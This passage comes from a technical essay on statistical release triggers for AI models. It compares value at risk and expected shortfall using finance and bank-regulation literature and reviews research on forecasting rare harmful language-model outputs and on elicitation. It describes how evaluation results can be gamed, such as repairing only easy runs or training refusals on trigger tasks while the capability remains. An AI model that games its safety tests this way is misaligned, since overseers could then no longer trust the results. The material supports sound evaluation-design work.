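All runs above the line count equally toward the quantile, so a developer that wants to pass will fix whichever are easiest to fix. If B had a sixth dangerous run, at 50, the quantile trigger would fire for B. Fixing that run alone would turn the trigger off, with the runs at 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 unchanged. ES would be 80 before and after the fix.

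Under the tail-average rule, repairing a severe run lowers ES more than repairing a mild one. When B's developer repairs a run, one of the runs at 40 takes its place in the tail, so repairing the run at 100 lowers ES by (100 − 40)/5 = 12 points, while repairing the run at 60 lowers it by only 4. Repairing the two worst runs brings ES to 58, below the line of 65, but repairing the two mildest brings it only to 70.

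This incentive is useful but limited. If the two worst behaviours are much harder to repair than the others, the developer can repair the runs at 60, 70 and 80 instead. This lowers ES to 62 and turns off the trigger, although the model still sometimes scores 90 and 100. Only a maximum trigger would require the developer to repair those two.

Under any of these rules, a repair may also lower the model's score more than its dangerous capability. Training the model to fail or refuse the particular tasks that set off the trigger lowers its score, but a slightly different request may still succeed. After a repair, the developer should therefore test the model on new tasks that the repair team has not seen, drawn from the same declared population.

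### Investors under a VaR limit

*Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) models how an investor plans around a VaR limit. The investor wants the highest expected utility from wealth at a future date. The limit caps the probability that wealth on that date falls below a set floor at a small value, such as 5%. The investor knows all the probabilities, trades continuously without transaction costs, and can buy protection against every possible outcome.

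The investor's best plan is to keep wealth exactly at the floor when the market does moderately badly and to leave the worst 5% of market outcomes unprotected. Protection against those outcomes is the most expensive, and reducing a loss doesn't help meet the limit if wealth still ends below the floor. The investor pays for protection in the moderately bad outcomes by accepting less wealth in all the others, including the worst 5%, so large losses are larger than they would have been without the limit.

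The plan also leaves a gap in the distribution of final wealth, just below the floor and exactly at the 5% point. This is where VaR is least stable, as the four-model example showed.

In the cases that Basak and Shapiro calculate, the VaR limit does fairly little harm compared with having no limit, making losses in the worst outcomes 1% to 10% larger. The difference is much greater when the VaR limit is compared with their proposed alternative, a cap on the expected loss below the floor. For an investor with logarithmic utility, a three-month horizon and a cap of 1% of initial wealth, losses in the worst 5% of outcomes are almost twice as large under the VaR limit as under the cap. Across all 81 combinations they compare, this ratio ranges from about 1 to 16. Investors under the cap never lose more in the worst outcomes than they would without it.

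The cap counts losses below a fixed floor and weights them by market prices, whereas the ES tail always contains the same share of outcomes, so this result is not an argument for ES. *Risk management with weighted VaR* (Wei, 2018) places ES with VaR among the measures that allow investors to incur larger losses when losses occur. *On the equivalence between Value-at-Risk- and Expected Shortfall-based risk measures* (2020) studies a company that cares only about what is left after its debts. If the regulator's threshold is not too strict, a limit on either VaR or ES makes total default less likely but cannot prevent it.

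Armstrong and Brigo (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, conclude that in many standard market models, an ES limit doesn't at all reduce the utility available to a player who cares less and less about each further unit of loss. An example is a trader who can lose their job but doesn't bear the bank's losses. Such a player can risk an enormous loss that is so rare that the tail average stays within the limit. *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* (2019) traces the problem to positive homogeneity, one of the four properties of a coherent measure. If a profitable position has a measured risk of zero, so does the same position a thousand times larger, so a limit on the measure will never stop the position from growing.

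These results depend on the models used. *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model* finds that the possibility of sudden price jumps leads investors to buy more protection, which weakens the effect Basak and Shapiro describe. Armstrong and Brigo cite earlier work in which VaR limits perform better when the firm recalculates VaR as new information arrives. However, Basak and Shapiro report that their investor's plan keeps the same structure when the limit applies repeatedly.

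The analogy with AI developers is only partial, because a developer cannot buy protection on a market. The nearest equivalent to the price of protection is the cost of removing a dangerous behaviour. If the most severe behaviours are the hardest to remove, perhaps because they draw on skills that customers pay for, a quantile trigger gives the developer a reason to leave them in place as long as they occur in no more than 5% of runs. The developer no longer has that reason if the most severe behaviours are the easiest to remove.

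The investor's worst losses also grow because all protection comes out of one budget, whereas repairing a model's milder behaviours doesn't normally make its worst ones more dangerous. It could do so indirectly if the developer used the room gained under the quantile threshold to release a more capable model that succeeded no more often but did more damage when it succeeded.

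## Estimating a tail from a limited number of runs

The invented examples so far take each model's scores as given. In a real evaluation, the scores are a sample of what the model might do, and another hundred runs on the same tasks would produce different scores. The developer has to estimate the tail from that sample, which is hard when runs are expensive. Few developers would do a hundred runs of a test like Astra's 29-hour attack on a browser.

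With ten runs, the worst 5% is half a run, so ES is the highest score. VaR is also the highest score, because 95% of ten is 9.5, which rounds up to ten. The same is true for any number of runs below 20, so a developer that applies either rule to so few results is using a maximum trigger.

Larger samples can still miss the outcomes that matter, and neither rule can account for an outcome that never appeared in testing. If model D has a 1% chance of scoring 100 on each run, there is a 37% chance (0.99^100) that 100 independent runs will include no such score. If D's one run at 100 had scored 10 instead, its ES would have been 42 rather than 54.

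Chance also affects results that are common enough to appear. C set off the quantile trigger because six of its 100 runs reached the line. If 6% is C's true rate, there is a 44% chance that five or fewer runs in a new set of 100 would reach the line, which would leave the trigger off.

### What clean runs can rule out

Suppose none of n independent runs reached the line. If more than 5% of outcomes were truly at or above the line, the chance of this result would be less than 0.95^n, which is 4.8% for n = 59. So 59 runs that all stay below the line support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the 95th percentile is below the line. The confidence level limits how often the method misleads the developer, and it is separate from the choice of percentile.

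This result holds for any distribution of severity. If one run reaches the line, the developer needs 93 runs to support the same claim, and if two do, 124, so with 100 runs it can allow only one to reach the line. By this standard, the developer could clear D at the line of 45 but not A, which has three runs above it, even though D is the model with a run that scored 100.

Rarer outcomes require far more runs. Supporting the same claim about the 99th percentile takes 299 clean runs, and ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. Ten clean runs rule out only rates above 26%.

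The runs also have to be independent, and repeated attempts at the same task may not be. If the five attempts at each of the 20 tasks in the first example always ended the same way, the 100 runs would contain no more information than 20 runs, and 20 clean runs rule out only rates above 14%.

### Why the tail average needs a ceiling

No comparable result exists for ES unless severity has a known maximum, because of a theorem that Bahadur and Savage published in 1956. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states the theorem for values with no upper or lower limit: any method that gives a valid confidence interval for the mean of every distribution must give intervals of infinite expected length. Severity scores usually have a lower limit of zero, but *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) reports that a useful upper bound on the mean of nonnegative values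 is still impossible without further assumptions.

To prove this, we add a tiny chance of an enormous value to any distribution. We can make the chance small enough that a sample of n runs almost certainly doesn't contain the value, then make the value large enough to raise the mean as far as we like. The data then look the same with or without the extra value, so a valid interval has to allow for both means.

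ES is the mean of the worst 5% of outcomes, so the same argument applies to it. Suppose each run of a model has a one-in-a-million chance of an outcome with a severity of 5 million. This adds about 5,000,000 × 0.000001 / 0.05 = 100 points to ES. A test of 100 runs would miss the outcome 99.99% of the time.

A known maximum solves the problem, but the number of runs then depends on how high the maximum is. Suppose every run scores 10 or less. The highest score in n clean runs tells the developer, at 95% confidence, that at most a share q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) of outcomes lies above it. In the worst case, all of that share sits at the maximum score M and the rest of the tail is at 10, so that

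ES ≤ 10 + (M − 10) × q / 0.05

| Highest possible score | Clean runs needed to show VaR is below 45 | Clean runs needed to show ES is below 65 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 59 | 97 |
| 1,000 | 59 | 1,077 |
| 10,000 | 59 | 10,882 |
| no maximum | 59 | no number is enough |

When outcomes are scored from 0 to 100, estimating the tail average takes less than twice as many runs as estimating the quantile. But the upper limit of 100 is a choice, and if the worst real outcomes are a hundred times worse than that, the 97 runs are much weaker evidence than they seem.

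*Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) builds a general method on the same reasoning. The method sorts the observed losses and calculates how much of the distribution probably lies at or below each one, whatever the distribution's shape. The result is a step function that, with a chosen probability, stays below the true P(L ≤ x), which sets an upper limit on every quantile at once. Averaging these limits over the tail gives an upper limit on ES. The step function reaches 1 only at the highest possible loss, so if losses have no maximum, the limit on ES is infinite.

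In the image-recognition experiment, the guarantee was looser for ES than for VaR. The best guarantee for VaR was a loss of 0.166, compared with an actual loss of 0.132. For ES, the best guarantee was 0.419, about twice the actual figure of 0.207.

*Prompt Risk Control* (2023) applied the method to language models. It measures each candidate prompt's losses on a validation set and bounds VaR or ES for all the candidates together, so that a developer can choose among them safely. Bounds on both measures have thus existed for language models for several years, but they were meant for choosing prompts rather than deciding whether to release a model.

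Later work has tightened the bounds but still needs a maximum loss. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) includes a bound on ES for losses that lie between two known values. Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026) make the same assumption in *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*. They consider how many of m future losses will fall into each gap between n observed ones and prove that, if there are no ties, every possible set of counts is equally likely. In an image-labelling test with 200 observed losses on a scale from 0 to 1, their method came within 0.08 of the chosen limit on ES on average, compared with about 0.33 for the earlier methods with guarantees.

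Their result on allocations also matters for release decisions. The chance that none of m future runs will be worse than the worst of n test runs is n/(n + m). After 100 tests, the chance that the next 900 runs contain nothing worse is only 10%, even if users do exactly what the testers did.

### Which measure needs more data

Several studies in finance have found ES harder to estimate than VaR. *Comparative Analyses of Expected Shortfall and Value-at-Risk* (Yamai and Yoshiba, 2002) and *Value-at-risk versus expected shortfall* (Yamai and Yoshiba, 2005) both showed that ES needs a larger sample for the same accuracy. *Why risk is so hard to measure* (Danielsson and Zhou, 2015) found that forecasts of either measure are extremely uncertain in small samples, and that VaR has the smaller estimation error.

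Heavy tails, in which extreme values are relatively common, widen the gap. *Uncertainty Comparison Between Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared VaR at 99% with ES at 97.5%, which are nearly equal when losses are normally distributed, and found that VaR was less uncertain when tails were heavier. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (Kolla, Prashanth and colleagues, 2018) gives error bounds for VaR estimates that place no restriction on the tail, but its bounds for ES require the tail to shrink at least as fast as an exponential one. When the tolerated error is small, the number of runs these bounds require grows with the inverse square of that error for both measures, so halving the error takes four times as many runs.

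However, one of their two bounds for VaR depends on how densely outcomes cluster around the quantile, and capability tests may produce almost no outcomes near it. Consider a model that scores 100 in 4% of runs and 10 otherwise. Its true VaR is 10 and its true ES is 82. In a test of 100 runs, the measured VaR is 10 if five or fewer runs succeed and 100 if six or more do, which happens in 21% of tests. The measured ES is within 18 points of the true value in 77% of tests. Its root-mean-square error is 26 points, compared with 41 for VaR. The advice from finance that VaR needs less data should therefore not be applied to tests where attacks either fail early or succeed completely.

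Measured ES is also too low on average in small samples. In this example it averages about 75, although the true value is 82. Rockafellar and Uryasev proved that ES is the lowest value its formula can give when VaR may be replaced with any number c. Measured ES uses the c that gives the lowest result for its particular sample, so its average over many samples can't be higher than the true ES and is usually lower. A developer that runs fewer tests will therefore tend to get a lower tail average, which gives developers an incentive to test less.

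### Extrapolating with extreme value theory

To say anything about outcomes worse than those observed, a developer has to assume something about the shape of the tail. Extreme value theory offers a reason for one particular assumption. For a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which outcomes exceed a high threshold u approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(L > u + y, given L > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

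Here σ sets the scale and ξ (xi) the shape. If ξ is negative, the tail ends at a maximum severity. If ξ is zero, the tail is exponential, and each extra point of severity reduces the probability by the same factor. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy, and doubling an already extreme severity divides its probability by a roughly constant factor.

For ξ below 1, the formula gives ES directly from VaR:

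ES = (VaR + σ − ξu) / (1 − ξ)

As the confidence level approaches 1 in a heavy tail, VaR grows without limit and the terms σ and ξu become negligible, so the ratio of ES to VaR approaches 1/(1 − ξ). This limit is 2 at ξ = 0.5 and 5 at ξ = 0.8. At ξ = 1 or above, ES is infinite because severity rises at least as fast as probability falls.

Suppose that 10% of outcomes score above 40 on a scale with no maximum, and that σ is 10. The two measures at α = 0.95 then depend on the shape as follows:

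| Shape ξ | VaR | ES |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.9 | 56.9 |
| 0.5 | 48.3 | 76.6 |
| 0.8 | 49.3 | 136.3 |
| 0.9 | 49.6 | 236.2 |
| 1 | 50.0 | infinite |

VaR changes by about three points across the table, while ES goes from below the line of 65 to infinity. A tail-average trigger on an open-ended scale is therefore largely a test of ξ, which is hard to estimate from a few runs. In large samples, the standard error of the usual maximum-likelihood estimate is about (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of outcomes above the threshold. With ten such outcomes and a true ξ of 0.5, the error is about 0.47, so it would be hard to tell an exponential tail from one with an infinite average. A hundred outcomes above the threshold would reduce the error to 0.15, but in this example that would take about 1,000 runs.

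Assuming a Pareto-type tail can still be worthwhile. *Extreme Conditional Tail Moment Estimation under Dependence* uses this assumption to estimate ES, and in its simulations the result was often more accurate than existing estimates. But a severity scale for AI may not have such a tail. If the scale stops at 100, an ES of 136 is impossible, and the fitted curve must become inaccurate somewhere below 100.

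### Forecasting the worst query

Testers can ask a language model the same question many times and measure how often it produces a harmful answer, which most financial data do not allow. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this frequency the elicitation probability of a query. It can be informative even if no test produced the harmful behaviour, since a query with a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing it is a greater risk than one with a one-in-a-billion chance.

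They want to forecast how high this probability will be for the worst of the n queries that users send after release. They convert each probability p in the test to a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory suggests that these scores should rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries, so they fit a line and extend it to n queries.

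Suppose the worst query in a hundred has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst in a thousand has a probability of one in 10,000. Then −log p has fallen by a third. If it follows a straight line on log-log axes, it will fall by another third with each tenfold increase in queries. The forecast is then about one in 460 for the worst query in 10,000 and about one in 60 for the worst in 100,000.

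Jones and colleagues tested this method on Claude models, with generated requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all their settings for the worst query. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries, rather than only the highest ones, did so in 72%. This difference is important for safety decisions because an underestimate gives false reassurance.

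A large deployment can be risky even if each query carries little risk. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one is 63%. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast the total risk over all queries. Neither a quantile nor a tail average of the individual probabilities gives this total directly.

The forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many queries as the test, whereas a popular model receives billions of queries a day. They also rely on the assumption that users' queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Attackers who adapt to the model will break this assumption, and ordinary users who find new uses for it may too.

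*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the line can be badly misleading even without such a change. If one prompt in a hundred million is dangerous, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion prompts after release will contain about a hundred. The highest test scores then come from other kinds of prompt, and extending the line through them doesn't predict how the dangerous ones will score. Forecasts were also too low on real user prompts marked as toxic. For all eleven language models tested, they underestimated the probability that the worst prompt would make the model open its reply with an offensive word.

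Their remedy is to train the model to reduce the forecast's error. They repeatedly split a large set of training inputs into a small test set and a large set that stands in for deployment, make the forecast, and update the model. In one experiment, a language model had to keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 usually contained none, but a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. In a second experiment, an agent had to avoid traps in a grid. This training reduced the error by a factor of 14, about as much as training the agent to perform better did.

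Training that makes a tail more predictable can also make it more dangerous. When Schwarzer and Niekum removed the safeguards from one version of their training, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Their main method blocks changes that would improve the forecast by raising a risk score, and in the password game it greatly reduced the highest risk as well. They trained models of at most 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the method works for a frontier model. A developer that used it would also need fresh tests, because the training directly changes the scores that the trigger uses.

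### Measuring rare answers without waiting for them

The forecasts need an elicitation probability for each test query, and measuring a small probability by repeated sampling is slow. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, by Angell and colleagues, first tests what repeated sampling can reveal. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around refusals, and sampled 10,000 answers to each. An automated judge decided whether each answer was harmful. The table compares the results with those from a single answer in which the model always chose the most likely next word.

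| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A developer that sent each request once would have considered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B equally safe. After enough samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to more of the requests.

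To avoid sampling thousands of answers, the researchers use importance sampling. They draw answers from an altered version of the model that produces harmful ones much more often, and then correct for the alteration. If p(x) is the probability that the original model gives answer x, q(x) is the probability that the altered version does, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k answers is

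(1/k) × the sum of h(x) × p(x)/q(x) over the k answers

The ratio p(x)/q(x) reduces the weight of answers that the alteration made more likely. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 answers and the altered version does so half the time. Of 500 answers from the altered version, about 250 are harmful, with an average weight of 0.0002. The estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001, which matches the original model's rate. A sample of 500 answers from the original model would contain no harmful answers 95% of the time.

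In practice the weights vary, and the estimate is reliable only if the altered version fails in much the same ways as the original. Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with direct counts from 10,000 answers. The estimates generally matched the counts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities near one in 10,000. The method's accuracy is least certain for the rarest harms, because direct counts of such rare events are themselves uncertain and the comparison left out requests for which the count was zero.

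The estimator measures how often harm occurs, not how severe it is. The judge uses a five-point scale, but the researchers treat the top two grades as harmful and the rest as harmless. For a quantile or tail-average trigger, a developer would have to repeat the estimate at several levels of severity. The estimate would also require access to the model's internals, which an outside tester may not have.

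Long tasks pose a further difficulty. The experiments used single answers from models that don't reason at length, but a cyberattack may take hundreds of steps. A run's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, so if the altered version makes each of 1,000 successive words just 1% more likely, the run's weight falls by a factor of about 21,000. A few runs with unusually large weights could then dominate the estimate. The researchers gave a formula for conversations with several turns but did not test it.

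### When the tests draw out too little

Small changes in wording can matter more than the number of samples. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each of 309 requests in 25 ways without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewrite. A sample of 10,000 answers to the original wording would almost certainly have contained no harmful ones.

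They also used some of these rewrites to predict the highest risk among the others, and the predictions were reliable. But if they divided the rewrites at random, as their description suggests, nearly every request would have had versions in both groups. The test would then show that the method can predict the effect of new wordings, which is easier than predicting the risk of new kinds of request.

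Too little elicitation is therefore a separate sampling problem. The 59 clean runs support a claim only about the prompts, tools and time limits that the testers used. More runs under the same conditions would make the developer more certain about the distribution of results under those conditions, but would not show what a better-equipped attacker could achieve.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model this problem for a tester who reports the highest level of danger observed. They assume that danger lies on a single scale and that a test never shows more danger than the model is capable of, so the estimate can only be too low. A function r(u) describes how sensitive the tests are at each level u. If the model's true level is T, the chance that the tests detect nothing above a level y is

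exp(−∫ r(u) du), with u running from y to T

Suppose the true level is 80, the release threshold is 60, and the sensitivity is 0.05 per point everywhere. The integral is 0.05 × 20 = 1, so the probability that the tests miss the crossing is e^(−1), or 37%. The highest level observed averages about 60, which is 20 points below the true level. Doubling the sensitivity would cut the chance of a miss to 14%. If the developer has no tests for levels above 60, the sensitivity there is zero, and the developer will never detect the crossing, however many easier tests it runs.

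Limited testing therefore weakens the maximum trigger, as it does the other two. Bova and colleagues recommend that developers building up their tests divide their investment between tests near the current estimate and tests for much more severe dangers. The model can help developers reason about such choices, but it doesn't provide a ready-made error rate, because nobody knows the sensitivity of real tests well and the model omits grading errors, which can also raise the highest score.

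Better elicitation and more runs both raise the chance of detection, but they often require very different amounts of effort. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 0.1% of runs with basic tools and in 5% with good ones. A hundred runs would produce at least one success 99.4% of the time with the good tools, but less than 10% of the time with the basic ones. Even a thousand runs with the basic tools would produce no successes 37% of the time.

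## Outliers, later checks and the experience of bank regulation

Bank regulators adopted value at risk (VaR) in the 1990s and have spent more than a decade replacing it with expected shortfall (ES). They kept VaR for checking banks' models against later results, partly because ES is harder to check. Statisticians have also objected that one wrong observation can distort ES, and both problems matter for a release trigger.

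### From VaR to ES

In 1989 Dennis Weatherstone, the new chairman of J.P. Morgan, asked for a daily report that measured and explained the firm's risks. The bank later gave its method, RiskMetrics, to other firms for free, and the 1994 technical document made VaR popular among investment banks. In 1996 the Basel Committee, through which central banks and supervisors agree on international standards, let banks use their own models to decide how much capital to hold against trading losses. The models had to calculate the 99% VaR over ten days, a loss that a bank should exceed in only one ten-day period out of a hundred. Banks had to hold capital of at least three times that amount.

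Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues (2001), in *An Academic Response to Basel II*, warned that the Basel Committee had chosen a poor measure of risk when better ones were available. They argued that the usual models underestimated the chance of many assets falling together, and that banks' own reactions create part of the risk. If many banks have similar VaR limits, a fall in prices can push them all over their limits at once, and they then all sell, which lowers prices further.

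In the crisis of 2008, banks' capital was too low to absorb their trading losses. The Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) lists several faults in the 1996 rules. Ten-day VaR did not adequately capture credit risk or the difficulty of selling assets in a crisis, and it encouraged banks to take on tail risk. It also relied on recent prices, so it was low in the calm years before the crisis and rose once the crisis began. In 2009 the committee added a second VaR, calculated from a period of stress, and its *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2012) proposed moving to ES.

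Most of these faults have little to do with the choice between VaR and ES, which weakens the crisis as evidence against VaR. An ES calculated from the same calm years would also have been too low, so the Basel Committee changed the data as well as the measure. The capital chapter of its *Internal models approach* requires a 97.5% ES that reflects the worst twelve months for the bank's portfolio in a record going back to at least 2007. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent of this stress period is strong elicitation.

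The committee also limits how much a bank can gain from spreading its risks, because correlations between markets are unstable in a crisis. The bank calculates ES for its whole portfolio and separately for each broad class of risk, such as interest rates or shares. It then averages the overall figure and the sum of the separate ones. In the earlier example of two independent domains, the ES of the total was 103.2 and the separate values added up to 160, so this method would give 131.6. A developer that wanted to add severities across domains, but didn't know how the domains interact, could use the same method.

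### Matching the two measures

When the committee moved from value at risk to ES, it lowered the confidence level from 99% to 97.5%, expecting the new measure to capture a broadly similar level of risk. For a normal distribution with a mean of zero, 99% value at risk is 2.33 standard deviations and 97.5% ES is 2.34. The two differ more when extreme losses are more common. The table compares the normal distribution with Student's t distributions, whose tails become heavier as the number of degrees of freedom falls. Each figure is in units of the distribution's own scale.

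| Distribution of losses | 99% VaR | 97.5% ES | ES higher by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.33 | 2.34 | 0.5% |
| Student's t, 4 degrees of freedom | 3.75 | 3.99 | 7% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 4.54 | 5.04 | 11% |
| Student's t, 2 degrees of freedom | 6.96 | 8.83 | 27% |

For a Pareto tail with shape ξ, the ratio of the two measures is

97.5% ES / 99% VaR = 2.5^(−ξ) / (1 − ξ)

The 2.5 comes from the widths of the two tails, 2.5% and 1%. The ratio is 1.26 at ξ = 0.5 and 2.4 at ξ = 0.8. The switch therefore makes little difference to a bank with roughly normal losses but a large difference to a bank with very heavy tails.

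A developer could match its two triggers in the same way. For normally distributed scores, VaR at 95% is about equal to ES at 87.5%, which averages the worst eighth of the runs. At that level, the four invented models have these values:

| Invented model | VaR at 95% | ES at 87.5% |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 36.4 |
| B | 40 | 50 |
| C | 50 | 38.8 |
| D | 40 | 39.6 |

With a line of 45 for both measures, the quantile trigger fires only for C and the tail-average trigger only for B. The rules still give different results for these two models, even though neither is stricter for normally distributed scores. But matching the rules this way widens the tail, which gives rare results less weight. D's one run at 100 is now averaged with eleven and a half lower-scoring runs, so D's tail average is barely higher than C's.

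### How far the standard applies in 2026

The Basel Committee adopted the new market-risk framework in January 2016 and revised it in January 2019. Its members agreed to apply it by 2022, then postponed the deadline to 2023. Most of the timetable below comes from the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026).

| Jurisdiction | Position in early December 2026 |
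|---|---|
| Canada and Japan | already implemented |
| European Union | due to apply from 1 January 2027, with temporary relief until the end of 2029 |
| United Kingdom | standardised approach expected in 2027, internal models in 2028 |
| United States | proposed in March 2026, final vote expected in December |

The American proposal would replace VaR with a measure based on ES that "better accounts for tail risk" (Federal Reserve, *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework*, 2026). It gives banks more credit for diversification than the Basel standard does, according to a memo by Federal Reserve staff (Aiken, Barger and colleagues, *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal*, 2026). Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, expects a final vote this month (Schroeder, *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules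 by end of year*, 2026). An investor newsletter gives the date as 10 December (Gayed, *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*, 2026).

The European Union postponed the rules twice, by a year each time, mainly because other jurisdictions, especially the United States, were moving more slowly, which might have put European banks at a disadvantage. The relief measures let a bank whose capital requirement would rise offset the increase with a multiplier. An AI developer that adopts a stricter trigger than its competitors could face similar pressure to delay or soften it.

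The European Commission also notes that very few banks worldwide have adopted internal models under the new framework. The others use a standardised approach, in which regulators set the risk weights and the bank doesn't estimate its own ES. So there is still little evidence of how well capital requirements based on banks' own ES estimates work in a crisis. The Basel regulators found the case for ES persuasive, but their decision doesn't yet show that it protects banks better.

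### Why banks still check their models with VaR

Banks that set capital by ES still use VaR for backtesting, the practice of comparing past forecasts with what then happened. Each day, the bank's model forecasts a loss that the bank should exceed only 1% of the time. If the actual loss is larger, the day counts as an exception. The backtesting chapter of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* sets the consequences by the number of exceptions in 250 trading days:

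| Exceptions | Zone | Capital multiplier | Chance if the model is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | green | 1.50 | 89.2% |
| 5 to 9 | amber | 1.70 to 1.92 | 10.8% |
| 10 or more | red | 2.00, or loss of permission to use the model | 0.02% |

The last column assumes that exceptions occur independently. The check is fairly imprecise, since a model whose losses exceed the forecast 3% of the time, three times as often as they should, still has a 13% chance of landing in the green zone. The forecasts cover one day because traders change their positions too much in ten days for a ten-day forecast to be a fair test.

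An individual trading desk can no longer use its own model if it has more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level or more than 30 at the 97.5% level in twelve months. A correct model would average about 2.5 exceptions at 99% and 6.25 at 97.5%. If the bank can't produce the forecast or the result for a day, that day also counts as an exception, so a bank can't improve its record by losing data. A developer could likewise count an ungraded run as having reached the line until someone grades it.

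Outside testers could also backtest a developer's claims. Suppose a developer states that 5% of runs reach the line, and a tester then makes 250 fresh, independent runs on tasks from the same population. If the developer's figure is right, the tester should find about 12 or 13 runs at or above the line and would have less than a 5% chance of finding 19 or more. A count that high would be good evidence that the figure was too low.

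Counting the runs that reach the line ignores how severe they are, as the quantile does. ES is harder to check because it is an average of the worst runs, and no single run shows whether that average is right.

### Scoring a forecast of the tail

There is also a mathematical obstacle. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a forecast once the outcome is known. Statisticians call a quantity elicitable if some scoring rule gives its true value the lowest average penalty of any forecast. Squared error does this for the mean. For the 95th percentile, a suitable penalty is 0.95 for each point by which the outcome exceeds the forecast and 0.05 for each point by which it falls short. If five outcomes out of a hundred lie above the forecast, raising the forecast by one point reduces the penalty on those five by 5 × 0.95 = 4.75 and increases the penalty on the other 95 by 95 × 0.05 = 4.75, so the forecaster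 gains nothing by moving it.

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2011) showed that no scoring rule does this for ES. An example from the discussion of pooling proves it. A model that scores 100 in 3% of runs and 0 in the rest has an ES of 60, as does a model that scores 60 in every run. If a suitable rule existed, 60 would be the best forecast for each model. In a pool with equal numbers of runs from each model, the average penalty for any forecast is the mean of its average penalties for the two models, so 60 would also be the best forecast for the pool. But the pool's ES is 72, so no such rule can exist.

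This result led to doubts about whether anyone could backtest ES at all. Fissler and Ziegel (2016), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, showed that VaR and ES are elicitable as a pair, which means that a scoring rule can judge a forecast of both together. If v is the forecast of VaR and e the forecast of ES, and ES is positive, one such rule is

penalty = (1/e) × [v + (L − v)⁺ / (1 − α)] + ln e

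The average of the part in square brackets over all outcomes is Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula with v in place of c, so it is lowest, and equal to ES, when v equals VaR. With v at that value, the average penalty is ES/e + ln e, which is lowest when e equals ES. For B, with v at 40, the average penalty is 5.38 for a forecast of 80, the true ES, 5.43 for 60 and 5.41 for 100.

Acerbi and Székely (2014), in *Back-testing Expected Shortfall*, objected that elicitability matters for ranking rival forecasts but not for testing whether one forecast is too low. Regulators mostly need the test. One of the statistics they proposed, with the sign changed so that higher is worse, is

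Z = (sum of L/ES over the days when L exceeds VaR) / (n(1 − α)) − 1

Z averages zero if the forecasts are correct. Over 250 days at 97.5%, the expected number of exceptions, n(1 − α), is 6.25. Suppose two banks each have six. At the first, the average loss on those days equals the forecast ES, so Z is −0.04. At the second, the average loss is twice the forecast, so Z is 0.92. Counting exceptions alone would miss this difference. Acerbi and Székely found that a limit of about 0.7 on Z gives a false alarm roughly 5% of the time for tails of many different shapes.

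Emmer and colleagues suggested a simpler check that approximates ES by the average of several quantiles and backtests each one. The Basel Committee does a rough version of this by checking trading desks at two quantile levels.

The lack of elicitability is therefore a small objection to a tail-average trigger. It would matter if a developer wanted to compare two methods of forecasting the tail, but they could then score VaR and ES forecasts together. The bigger problem is finding enough severe runs to test.

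### One wrong run

Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010) objected in *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures* that estimates of ES from past data are not robust, while estimates of VaR usually are. They call an estimate robust if a small change in the data-generating distribution can change the estimate only a little. They concluded that robustness conflicts with subadditivity, the property that makes ES attractive for adding up risks.

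Model A shows the difference. Suppose a grader makes a mistake on one of the ninety runs that should score 10:

| Score recorded for the run | VaR | ES |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (correct) | 40 | 46 |
| 100 | 42 | 57.6 |
| 1,000 | 42 | 237.6 |
| 10,000 | 42 | 2,037.6 |

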